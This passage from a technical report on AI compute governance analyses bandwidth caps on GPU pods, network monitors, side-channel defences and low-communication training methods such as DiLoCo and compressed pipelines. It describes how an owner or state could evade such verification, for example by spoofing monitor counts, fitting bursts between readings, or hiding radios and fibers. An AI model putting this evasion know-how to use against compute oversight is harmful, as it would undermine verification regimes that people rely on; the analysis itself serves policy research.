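Cankaya and colleagues also mention that chatbot services that stream answers to users wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod running Llama 405B generates about 8,000 tokens per second. With the formatting, its output would rise from 17 KB/s to 1.6 MB/s, or 13 times the cap Scher and Thiergart propose. To stay under the cap, the pod would have to send bare tokens through the limiter and leave the formatting to servers outside.

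### Training and inference on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, connected by an ordinary 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link. A small program on each server collected the network counters, and a database stored a reading every 15 seconds. Their graphs show five-minute averages.

For the forbidden activity, they used all four GPUs to further train two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion weights) and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights. In both cases, 2 to 3 GB/s crossed the link. The training software kept only part of the model on each GPU and fetched the rest over the network as needed, so the servers exchanged weights as well as gradients. A developer who knew about the limit would not train this way.

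Text inference with Llama 2 70B produced about 10 KB/s, at least 200,000 times less. Image generation produced more traffic, peaking at around 700 KB/s when the servers received one request every two seconds for a 1024 by 1024 pixel image. Five-second video clips caused less traffic than the images because they took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB/s. All three kinds of inference stayed below it once the model had loaded, but loading exceeded it. At 1 MB/s, the 140 GB of Llama 2 70B would take 39 hours to arrive.

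The image and video results resolve a concern that Scher and Thiergart left open, but only for a cap far looser than theirs. A limit of 1 MB/s for two A100s is 500 KB/s per chip, while Scher and Thiergart's cap allows about 1 KB/s for each H100, a chip roughly three times as fast. Two A100s generating images used nearly six times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart's cap would allow for 128 H100s. The experiment confirms that training and inference traffic differ enormously at a small scale, but its limit cannot simply be applied to a large pod.

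### Detecting a transfer and blocking it

The prototype could raise an alert if traffic exceeded 1 MB/s or if more than 2 GB crossed the link within an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested it against DiLoCo, in which each server trained alone and exchanged updates with the other only once every 500 steps. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was silent between exchanges, but each exchange produced a burst of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, which was easy to detect because it was at least 150 times the 1 MB/s limit.

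This was an easy test because the simulated cheater didn't try to hide the bursts. A real cheater could send the same update slowly. At two bytes per weight, an update for the 8-billion-weight model is 16 GB, and with two servers, each has to send that amount once. This would take almost four and a half hours at 1 MB/s, or at least eight hours if the cheater stayed below 2 GB per hour. The cheater would avoid the alert, but each update would take hours, much as it would under a hard cap.

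The limit that exposed plain DiLoCo would probably miss a version that compressed its updates and sent them in the background, on the same four GPUs. If the cheater could shrink each update by a factor of 100, as Scher and Thiergart assumed, it would be 160 MB and cross the link in 2 minutes and 40 seconds. At one second per training step, 500 steps take more than eight minutes, so the servers could send each update while they worked on the next one, at an average of 320 KB/s. That would set off neither alert, and a hard cap of 1 MB/s would hardly slow the training.

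A hard cap is very effective against training that doesn't use such methods. Based on the measured traffic, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take 116 days to cross at 1 MB/s, compared with less than an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s. These times would be half as long if the traffic totals count both directions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they give no slowdown factor from a run under the cap.

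An alert also depends on when the monitor takes its readings. The link could carry 16 GB in 1.3 seconds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an owner could fit such a burst between two readings of the transfer rate. They consider totals more reliable because the hourly total would still include the burst. A hard cap doesn't have this weakness because it also applies between readings.

A hard cap also blocks honest traffic that exceeds it, such as a new model or a rush of image requests. An alert lets the traffic through, and somebody asks the owner to explain it. But alerts can be too strict as well. A server that sent images at 700 KB/s for an hour would stay below the hard cap, but its total of 2.5 GB would set off the hourly alert.

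### Numbers that the owner could falsify

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their implementation "trivially spoofable". The monitoring program runs on the owner's servers, and they think an average developer could make it report false numbers. It covered only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, so it would have missed traffic over a management network or a second card.

Another weakness is that the tests used models that fit on one or two GPUs, while companies often spread a single model over dozens. Some of those arrangements send a lot of data between servers even during inference. The tests also left out reinforcement learning and LoRA, a fine-tuning method that changes only a small fraction of the weights, so it requires sending much less data.

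The prototype is quick and inexpensive to install. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company's engineers could set up such a monitor in a couple of person-weeks, and they see it as a way to build confidence within one country. It seems adequate for a company that wants to show good faith to its own government. It can't prove that a state willing to cheat is complying unless the measurement is done on hardware that the state cannot alter.

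Attestation would partly help, because it can show that nobody has changed the monitoring program. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin also require the owner to attest that the program covers every link between servers, which a signature can't establish. The program has no information about a cable attached to a device it doesn't monitor, so someone has to inspect the cabling in person.

### Hidden radios, fibers and pipes

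Every limiter outside the chip works only if traffic can't bypass it. Lucid Computing would have inspectors open the GPU servers at least once to search for undeclared network parts, especially radios. After that, it would rely on cameras, locked enclosures and surprise inspections, though it leaves the details for later.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) goes through those details. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper assumes the opponent is a state that has agreed to inspections and will use any gap it can find, but only if it is unlikely to get caught.

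| Hidden route | Possible rate | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips | 37.5 KB/s close up, 12.5 KB/s through 15 cm of concrete | Sheet-metal enclosure and jamming |
| Ultrasound through steel | 2.2 MB/s through 6 cm | Air between racks, vibration-damping supports |
| Signals in power cables | At least a few hundred KB/s | Filters and jamming |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Tens of KB/s | Water that falls through air in a transparent tank |
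| Hidden optical fiber | As fast as a declared link | Inspection of cables, pipes and solid parts |

Most of these rates come from laboratory demonstrations under good conditions, or from estimates. The ultrasound result, for instance, needed clean, flat steel and a coupling gel. MIRI would also place a sheet of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

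The aim is to cut the combined capacity of all hidden routes to a few kilobits per second. At 5 Kb/s (about 0.6 KB/s), copying out the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years. A bandwidth cap can tolerate faster hidden routes. If the declared limit is 125 KB/s, a hidden route of 12.5 KB/s gives the owner only 10% more bandwidth. Stray radio signals from memory chips are then a minor concern, and inspectors could concentrate on purpose-built radios, fibers, power cables and steel.

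The power cables need particular care because, according to MIRI, commercial filters for secure buildings still let through slow signals, enough to carry roughly 1 to 8 KB/s per cable. A group of eight racks has 64 power cables, which together could carry 80 to 540 KB/s. That is comparable to a pod's entire declared allowance, so the design adds a jamming device to each cable.

MIRI estimates the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and inspectors, whom the author expects to cost more than the enclosure. It comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the full design and tried to defeat it.

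Inspectors would need to search only a sample of the pods. To repeat a training run the size of Llama 405B's, an owner with 100,000 H100s would need hidden links at 128 of the 782 pods. If inspectors chose 13 pods at random, they would have a 90% chance of picking at least one with hidden links. They would have fewer places to search than when looking for broken chips in a Fixed Set, but each search would take longer.

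The calculation assumes that searching a pod always finds the hidden link. A search is likely to find a spare cable, but much less likely to find a transmitter hidden inside a normal-looking component. MIRI's author is unsure whether inspectors or cheaters would have the advantage with hidden transmitters, and suggests that inspectors take some hardware away and dismantle it completely. At $4 million per rack, dismantling ten racks would destroy up to $40 million of equipment each time.

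## Training with rare synchronization: DiLoCo and its successors

A limiter that works as designed can still fail to stop a training run, because some training methods need less bandwidth than the limit allows. The best known of these is Distributed Low-Communication training, or DiLoCo. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed it as a way to train one model on several poorly connected clusters. The idea comes from federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without uploading their data.

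### Local steps and shared steps

In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model receives the same averaged gradient after each step, so the copies never differ. DiLoCo lets them drift apart for a while and then brings them back together. Each round has five stages:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others.
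3. Site m now has slightly different weights, θₘ. It subtracts them from the starting weights to get its update, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average their k updates: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimizer, uses Δ to calculate the shared weights for the next round.

The update contains one number per weight, so it is as large as a gradient, but each site sends it only once every H steps. Each site trains with AdamW, a standard method that keeps two running averages for every weight, and those averages never leave the site.

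The choice of outer optimizer mattered a lot. Only subtracting Δ would set the new weights to the plain average of the sites' weights, and Douillard and colleagues got poor results that way. Their version treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum, so part of each round's movement carries over into the next.

### The bandwidth each site needs

The average bandwidth is the size of the update divided by the time between exchanges:

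average bandwidth = S / (H × t)

Here S is the size of the update in bytes, H is the number of steps between exchanges, and t is the length of a step in seconds.

Suppose pods of 256 H100s train Llama 405B under the 1 GB/s cap in the US government's Fixed Set example. The update is 810 GB, and a step takes 6.2 seconds, as in Meta's run. If the pods keep training while they send, they need 810 / (1 × 6.2), or about 131 steps between exchanges. If they stop and wait, but exchange only every 500 steps, they train for 52 minutes and then wait 13.5. The slowdown factor is about 1.3. The 2023 method, with no compression at all, would therefore make that cap nearly useless, provided the model still learned well at that interval. (The calculation assumes that a server outside the pods averages the updates piece by piece as they arrive. In a ring, each pod would send almost twice as much.)

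DiLoCo lowers the average bandwidth but not the peak, because each site sends its whole update at once. The four-GPU test in Azure detected DiLoCo by these bursts. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removed most of the bursts by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging one fragment at a time while training continued. Combining this method with 4-bit updates cuts the bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

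### From 150 million weights to 72 billion

The first experiments were tiny. In the main one, eight copies of a model with 150 million weights exchanged updates every 500 steps. The resulting perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

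Adding copies helped less and less. With 64 copies, perplexity was 14.96, slightly worse than the 14.91 with 16 copies, although the larger run used four times as much computation. This is a bad sign for combining hundreds of pods. Epoch AI calculates from the later experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that going from one copy to eight does as much harm as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to perform equally well.

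By the same rule, 100,000 H100s in 782 pods of 128 would need about 3.7 times as much compute. A run of 10^26 operations would take almost four months instead of one, even if the pods had all the bandwidth DiLoCo needs. The limit on pod size would therefore slow training somewhat by itself, but the amount is uncertain because the rule comes from runs with at most eight copies of the model, and the penalty seems to be smaller for larger models.

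In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet. Up to 14 sites took part, each with eight H100s. They repeatedly trained for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent about eight minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of computation, so the method does not seem to have reduced quality much.

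*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run by 2026, which trained a model on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 17 in each round.

They used SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each site sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It saves the rest and adds them to the next update, so that small changes are eventually sent.

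| Run | Weights | Sites | Steps between exchanges | Reduction in outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023), main test | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 500 times |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | 200 times |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026), 4-bit version | 2 to 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 96 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 17 on average | 30 | about 2,200 times |
| Scher and Thiergart's assumption | 405 billion | 128 | 100 | 10,000 times |

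The last column compares each method with sending 16-bit gradients after every step, except that the first row assumes equal precision. Covenant-72B's published compression factor of 146 is relative to 32-bit numbers. Relative to the 16-bit gradients in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, it is 73, below the 100 they assumed. Covenant-72B also exchanged updates more often than they assumed. The total reduction in communication they assumed, to allow for better methods, is therefore four to five times what Covenant-72B, the largest public run, achieved.

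On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored lower, at 80.6% to Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on a different dataset nearly twice as large, so the comparison can't isolate how much the slow links hurt performance.

### Covenant-72B under a cap

According to Lidin and colleagues' figures, each update was about 2 GB and each round of 30 steps took 20 minutes. Outgoing traffic therefore averaged 1.7 MB/s, 13 times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s. To stay under that cap, a site would have to exchange updates every 400 steps instead of every 30. That interval is within the range Douillard and colleagues tested, but their model was about 500 times smaller.

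But the cap was meant for 128 H100s, which would finish the same step in about 3.4 seconds instead of 40. They would need to take roughly 4,600 steps between exchanges to stay within the cap. The same cap restricts faster pods more, so a regulator who applies one cap to pods of every size will restrict the small ones least.

Incoming traffic is a bigger obstacle for SparseLoCo. Every site downloads the updates of all the others, which comes to 38 GB per round with 20 sites. An outside server could add the updates together first, but each site chooses different values to send, so the sum of 20 updates can contain up to 20 times as many values as one update. This is a reason to cap incoming as well as outgoing data, since SparseLoCo needs more bandwidth for downloads than for uploads.

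Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, assuming connections of 62.5 MB/s in and 13.75 MB/s out. But at those speeds, uploading 2 GB of updates takes 145 seconds and downloading 38 GB takes ten minutes. The participants probably had faster connections, and the reported 94.5% of time spent calculating is too optimistic for a site limited to the assumed speeds.

### Google's tests and the newest variants

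*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026), from Google, gives a cleaner measure of quality because it compares models of the same design trained on the same data. It reports average benchmark accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary data parallelism. A central server collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, so one broken or slow site does not hold up the rest. In simulations with eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from about 25 GB/s to 105 MB/s for a model with 5 billion weights.

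Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 0.25 to 0.63 GB/s. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with ordinary data parallelism over the same distance. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The links Google used would comply with the government's example cap of 1 GB/s, but they are 2,000 to 5,000 times as fast as Scher and Thiergart's cap allows.

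The same paper shows that compression can fail abruptly. Cutting each value in the update from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Yet Covenant-72B trained well with 2-bit values, probably because its sites kept track of what they had left out of their updates. A limit based on one compression method can therefore be wrong by a large factor for another.

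More recent work aims to reduce the time sites spend waiting to synchronize. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), sites mix their weights approximately instead of computing an exact average in every round, and part of the exchange runs during training. This leaves small differences between the sites' copies of the model. The resulting models are comparable or nearly identical in quality to DiLoCo's, and failed connections disrupt training less.

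### The distance to the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, while Llama 405B, from 2024, took 79 times as many. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, then one of the largest models. Covenant-72B did not close the gap between decentralized runs and the largest models, because its computation was within the range of the runs Epoch AI had already counted.

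Epoch AI thinks decentralized training runs are small more because chips are hard to find than because bandwidth is low. It estimates that stronger compression and better overlap between communication and computation would allow a run like INTELLECT-1 to use about 250 times as much computation, or roughly 1.5 × 10^25 operations. But the largest active network it found performed 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times less than a leading data center.

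For comparison, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27. Decentralized runs had been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs will catch up this decade.

This is reassuring about volunteer networks but much less so about states. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes decentralized training, in which a community contributes the chips, from distributed training across several clusters. A state with 100,000 chips in capped pods would be doing distributed training. It already has the hardware that volunteer networks lack, so the public records probably understate what it could do.

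### Rahman's simulator

Rahman's May 2026 simulator of training on many small sites takes its size limit from a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the drafters set the connection-speed threshold at 25 Gb/s (3.1 GB/s) because almost no home or office has a connection that fast. Developers generally considered ordinary internet connections too slow for training.

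Rahman keeps each site within that limit and assumes a 100 Mb/s (12.5 MB/s) connection and about two years of training. Training stops there because a longer run would do worse than one that started later with better chips and methods. The two-year figure assumes a strict treaty, under which progress would be slow. Without a treaty, the same formula gives about four and a half months.

The simulator multiplies the operations the chips perform by several efficiency factors. Infrequent exchanges reduce useful computation by 2% to 10%, and compressing updates 150-fold reduces it by 1%. Averaging many copies of the model causes the largest loss, leaving 15% to 90% of the computation useful. Another factor applies if a developer splits the model between sites. Rahman then corrects separately for model size. A small site can hold only a small model, and training a small model for too long is wasteful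 because a larger one would reach the same quality with less computation.

| Target in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Worth, after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2, with 16 H100s each | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34, with 16 GH200s each | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 405B) | 625, with 50 A100s each | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
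| 10^26 | 4,706, with 16 H100s each | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The targets include the losses from distributing the work but not the correction for model size. With that correction, the 625 sites in the third row perform about 20 times as many operations as a single efficient cluster would need to train an equally good model. The 75,000 H100s in the fourth row run for up to two years. In one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in under six weeks.

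Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold for training computation and produce models as capable as the current frontier. The claim about thresholds is well supported at 10^24 operations, which needs only two sites, but the claim about capability goes further than the simulator's results. After the corrections, even the $3.8 billion run is equivalent to only about as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Rahman replies that the correction is too harsh, because developers often choose smaller models to make them cheaper to run. That is fair for moderate overtraining, but in the fourth row the model is trained on 51 times as much text as would be efficient.

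The estimates also depend on extrapolating to as many as 250 times the number of copies in the experiments. For 625 sites, Rahman's overall efficiency implies 6.6 times as much computation as one cluster, while Epoch AI's simpler rule gives 3.5. Rahman also assumes that the developer never runs out of fresh training text.

### Whether the Fixed Set still helps

Rahman recommends chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and a limit on memory, but not bandwidth caps. He is more favorable to the Fixed Set, which he says directly blocks the communication that DiLoCo needs. Whether it does depends entirely on how much bandwidth a pod has to the outside. Rahman's sites need less than 5 MB/s to reach 10^25 operations, and the government's example would give a pod 200 times that.

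*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argued in 2025 that limits on links would lose value as training needed less bandwidth. The evidence since then supports this for caps near 1 GB/s, which DiLoCo could already have worked within in 2023. The evidence is weaker for caps near 125 KB/s, because no public run has trained a large model with so little bandwidth. Incoming traffic in Covenant-72B would have exceeded that cap about 250-fold. The Fixed Set could remain useful, but only if its cap on outside bandwidth were thousands of times stricter than in the original example.

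### A full copy in every pod

In all the DiLoCo runs described here, each site must hold the complete model and everything needed to train it, which takes a lot of memory. Besides the weights, a site stores gradients, AdamW's two running averages and usually a more precise copy of the weights. For the largest models in Rahman's scenarios, the implied memory requirement is 14 to 16 bytes per weight.

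| Pod or site | Accelerator memory | Largest model at 14 to 16 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 80 to 91 billion weights |
| 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | 250 to 286 billion |
| 128 H100s | 10,240 GB | 640 to 731 billion |
| 72 GB200s (one rack) | 13,824 GB | 864 to 987 billion |
| 256 H100s | 20,480 GB | 1.3 to 1.5 trillion |

The second row shows why Rahman's developer often prefers the A100, a chip from 2020. Fifty A100s have about the same computing power as 16 H100s, which keeps them below the draft treaty's threshold, but they have three times the memory and can train a much larger model. To prevent this, Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 GB of memory. That would raise the cost of reaching 10^25 operations by about half, and a developer would need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality.

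Memory is a weak constraint for the pods in most cap proposals. A pod of 128 H100s has room for Llama 405B and, with some effort, for DeepSeek-V3, which needs all its experts in memory. Memory alone would rule out models of that size only if pods were much smaller.

A site can also stretch the limit somewhat by keeping data in the host processors' ordinary memory when the accelerators don't need it. Covenant-72B's sites kept the record of unsent changes there while the chips trained, then swapped it with AdamW's running averages when it was time to calculate the update. Eight B200s could therefore train a model that would otherwise have taken up nearly all their memory.

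Training a model too large to fit in any single pod requires pipeline parallelism between pods. Rahman's simulator uses this for the largest runs, which reduces their efficiency further.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning fits under a bandwidth cap more easily than DiLoCo because the pods that generate attempts at a task only have to send text. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, more than 800 machines generated attempts. Together they did about four times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights.

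A cap still limits how far this can scale. By the Llama 405B figures, one pod of 128 H100s can train on about 21,000 tokens per second or generate 8,000, so three generating pods can keep one training pod busy if it uses all their text. A thousand generating pods would help only if the developer discarded more than 99% of their text, which could make sense for very hard tasks, where few attempts succeed. Otherwise the developer would need more training pods, which would have to exchange weight updates again.

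The new weights also have to get back to the writing pods. According to Epoch AI, the writers in this kind of training usually work with a model two to five updates old. At 125 KB/s, sending the changes to Llama 405B's weights would take 18 hours, even if they were compressed 100-fold. In that time, the training pod would process 1.4 billion tokens, enough for hundreds of updates of a few million tokens each. The developer could instead alternate long periods of writing and training, but each improvement would then take days to reach the writing pods.

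Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster. Even a company that specializes in distributed training evidently found one cluster more convenient when it was available.

### Small adapters and separate experts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Llama 405B with LoRA, which trains a set of added weights called an adapter, and the adapter has a thousandth as many weights as the model. An update is then 810 MB at 16 bits per value and takes 1.8 hours to send at 125 KB/s. The pods could run about 1,000 training steps in that time. LoRA also reduces the memory needed, because only the adapter requires gradients and running averages.

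A bandwidth cap is thus a poor way to restrict fine-tuning. One pod is often enough, so it hardly matters that several could cooperate. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit fine-tuning with more than 10^23 operations, and a single pod of 128 H100s can perform that many in just over three weeks. But an adapter needs a capable model to start from, so being able to fine-tune doesn't help a state train a new model from scratch.

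Training experts separately needs the least communication. Each pod trains its own model on a different subject, such as law or programming, and the developer joins the models at the end with a router. A pod with a model of 70 billion weights sends 140 GB once, which takes 13 days at 125 KB/s. *FoMoE* (2026) proposes a related method that federates mixture-of-experts models so that no site has to hold a full copy.

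The drawback is that the pods learn little from one another. Douillard and colleagues already considered it a poor choice for sites to average their weights only once, at the end of training. A router avoids the averaging, but each expert must still learn everything the subjects share, such as grammar and basic facts, from its own pod's computation. In eight months, a thousand pods could train a thousand experts with 10^24 operations each. Much of that computation would be duplicated across the experts, so the combined model would be much less capable than a single model trained with 10^27 operations.

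## Splitting one model across pods: pipeline parallelism and the traffic-shaping design

DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at every site, so a developer can't use it alone for a model too large for one pod. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the layers. For every token, one activation vector crosses each boundary between pods in the forward pass, and one gradient vector of the same size returns in the backward pass.

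These vectors are tiny compared with the gradient of a whole model, but they must cross every boundary for every token. The pods therefore can't reduce traffic by exchanging data less often, as they can with DiLoCo, and can only make the vectors smaller.

### Tokens per second under a cap

A pod in the middle of the pipeline sends two vectors for each token, an activation to the next pod and a gradient to the previous one. It also receives two. The cap therefore limits its speed to:

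tokens per second = B / (2 × w × p)

Here B is the cap in bytes per second in each direction, w is the number of values in a vector, and p is the number of bytes per value. Llama 405B has vectors of 16,384 values at two bytes each. Under a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s), a pipeline of pods could train it at 1.9 tokens per second.

Scher and Thiergart tested their cap on a model better suited to cheating. A developer claims to be running inference on 128 pods of 128 H100s, but is secretly training one model across them as a long pipeline. The model is 128 times as deep as Llama 405B, with vectors of only 5,000 values. At two bytes per value, the cap of 125 KB/s allows 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the developer can reduce the traffic 100-fold. Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times the higher figure. The capped speeds count only activations,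 and including gradients halves them to 6.25 and 625.

The comparison with Meta's run exaggerates the effect of the cap, because the secret model is far larger than Llama. If each pod holds as many weights as Llama has in total, each token takes 128 times as much calculation, so the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second even without a cap. The cap then slows training by a factor of 16 with the 100-fold saving, or 32 if the gradients count too. A 32-fold slowdown leaves 625 tokens per second, or only 20 billion tokens in a year. The secret run would still be hopeless at that rate, but largely because 16,384 H100s are far too few for such a model.

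### Why activations are hard to compress

Most research on pipelines over slow links aims to train models on volunteers' computers. SWARM, a method from 2023, keeps several copies of each pipeline stage on unreliable machines and sends more work to the faster ones. Scher and Thiergart report that it used GPUs efficiently for models with a billion weights over links of 500 Mb/s (62.5 MB/s), and Lucid Computing cites a test below 200 Mb/s (25 MB/s). Even the slower links had up to 200 times the bandwidth of the 125 KB/s cap. SWARM mainly solved how to schedule work on machines that come and go, rather than how to reduce traffic.

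AQ-SGD, from 2022, reduced activations from 16 bits per value to between two and four, a four- to eightfold reduction. According to Lucid Computing, those results come from fine-tuning models with at most 1.5 billion weights, which is easier than training from scratch. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), matching a data center over ordinary internet connections requires a 100- to 300-fold reduction.

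Compression does more damage in a pipeline than in data parallelism. In data parallelism, the compressed gradients from several copies of the model are averaged, which cancels some of the errors. In a pipeline, each pod passes its errors to the next, and they build up from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model failed to train at all with any of three standard compression methods set to a factor of 100.

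Ramasinghe and colleagues, who work at the company Pluralis, avoid these errors in their own method by changing the model. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, a vector that passes to the next layer. Their method forces every layer to make its additions within the same small set of directions, for example 40 out of 4,096. The sender can then describe the total with 40 numbers, and the receiver, which has a list of the directions, can rebuild the full vector. The fixed part of each token's starting vector does not fit into the 40 directions, so every pod keeps a table of these fixed parts and adds the right one back.

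The receiver gets exactly what the sender had. A model restricted in this way might learn less, but Ramasinghe and colleagues found no such loss. Over links of 80 Mb/s (10 MB/s), a model with 2 billion weights trained at 592 tokens per second with compression and 36 without it, compared with 603 in a data center. They also spread a model with 8 billion weights over four regions of the world, with links as slow as 60 Mb/s, and it trained as fast as on machines in a single region. They used a smaller model, with 640 million weights, for a full-length training run, and it did slightly better than the uncompressed version.

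### Retests and larger runs

Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) got worse results with the same method in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*. They trained models with 150 million to 1 billion weights and compressed the activations by only four to eight times, yet the method raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% to 15%. The loss rose by up to 26% with AdamW, the optimizer for which Pluralis had designed the method.

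Janson and colleagues propose learning a separate set of directions for each boundary. At the same four- to eightfold compression, this kept the loss within about 2% of normal. They also tried to reach 16-fold compression by replacing groups of values with entries from a shared codebook. For the largest model, the loss rose by only 2% to 3%, but the average score on four multiple-choice tests fell from 44% to about 32%, close to the 31% expected from guessing. A model can therefore be seriously damaged even when its loss rises only slightly, and most claims that compression is harmless rely on loss or on perplexity, which is calculated from loss.

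Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) report in *ResBM* that they compressed the data passed between stages by a factor of 128, using a small trainable compressor at the end of each stage and a matching decompressor at the start of the next. After 26 billion tokens of pre-training, a model with 2 billion weights had a perplexity of 21.77, compared with 21.75 without compression. However, they trained the compressed model with Muon, a newer optimizer, and the uncompressed one with AdamW. Their tests show that uncompressed models also learn faster with Muon, so the comparison understates how much compression worsens perplexity.

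*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run, Pluralis-8B. Pluralis divided a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven stages and let volunteers host the middle five. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 volunteer machines took part, at most about 60 at a time, alongside the company's own. Each volunteer needed a download speed of at least 200 Mb/s. Pluralis had already trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on 36.6 billion tokens in 2025, according to its *What is Agora?*.

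| Method | Kind of training | Largest test | Reduction in values or bits sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQ-SGD (2022) | Fine-tuning | 1.5 billion weights | 4 to 8 times |
| Subspace networks (2025) | Pre-training | 8 billion weights, short run | 100 times |
| ResBM (2026) | Pre-training | 2 billion weights, 26 billion tokens | 128 times |
| Learned directions (2026) | Pre-training | 1 billion weights, about 20 billion tokens | 8 times, or 16 with serious damage |
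| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pre-training | 8.6 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 100 times |

Pluralis-8B trained at about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of computing power, that is 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves. This is good evidence that a compressed pipeline can run for weeks over the internet. It is weaker evidence about quality, because Avraham and colleagues compared it with a centralized run that used the same compression. The comparison shows that unreliable machines and slow links did little harm, but it does not measure the harm from compression. Training Pluralis-8B also took only 3.1 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,200 of what Llama 405B took.

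The factor of 100 is the reduction in the number of values. Avraham and colleagues' bandwidth estimate assumes four bytes per value, so a compressed vector is about 204 bytes. Compared with the two-byte values in Scher and Thiergart's example, the reduction in bytes is a factor of 50. About 15 GPUs shared each middle stage, so each GPU handled about 11,000 tokens per second and sent out roughly 4.6 MB/s of compressed vectors. That is 37 times what Scher and Thiergart would allow a pod of 128 H100s.

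Avraham and colleagues expect the problem to become easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of each vector but quadruples the calculation in each layer, so the chips need less bandwidth for the same amount of work. This helps only if each participant can hold a larger piece of the model. A pod's memory is fixed, and once it is full, a wider model means fewer layers per pod. The pod then does about as much calculation per token as before but sends larger vectors.

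### A router that picks pods at random

In Pluralis-8B, ordinary computers without GPUs collected the output of each stage and passed it to the next, so the GPUs that held successive stages never sent activations directly to each other. Banning only direct traffic between pods would not have stopped this, because to the pods these relays look like users sending requests and receiving answers.

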